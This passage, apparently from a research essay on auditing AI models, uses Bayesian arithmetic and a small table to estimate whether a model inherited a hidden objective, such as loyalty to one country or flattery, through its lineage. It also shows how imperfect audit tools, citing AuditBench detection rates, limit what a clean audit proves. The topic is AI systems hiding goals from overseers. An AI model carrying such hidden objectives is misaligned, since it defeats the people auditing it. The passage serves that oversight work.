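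Now suppose an audit of S finds the objective. The auditor has to compare two explanations, inheritance (29%) and independent development (5% of the remaining 71%, or about 3.6%). The probability of inheritance is then 0.287 / (0.287 + 0.036), or 89%. The result depends heavily on how common such objectives are:

| Probability that S inherited the objective, once an audit has found it | 5% of models develop it independently | 30% of models develop it independently |
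|---|---|---|
| Without a lineage test | 56% | 18% |
| After a lineage match | 89% | 57% |

A match is therefore strong evidence of inheritance when the objective is unusual, such as loyalty to one particular country, and much weaker evidence when it is something like flattery, which many kinds of training encourage. Nobody has measured the 30% inheritance rate for real lineages. The ratios in the Cisco and VAIL report describe how similar models are, not how often traits pass between them, so they can't be used to estimate that rate.

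If an audit of S finds nothing, that is only limited evidence that S lacks the objective. After the lineage match, the probability that S has the objective from either source is about 32%. Suppose the auditor's tools never raise a false alarm. If they find hidden behaviours 58% of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean result lowers the probability to 17%. If they find them 22% of the time, the average for the hardest models in that benchmark, a clean result lowers it only to 27%.
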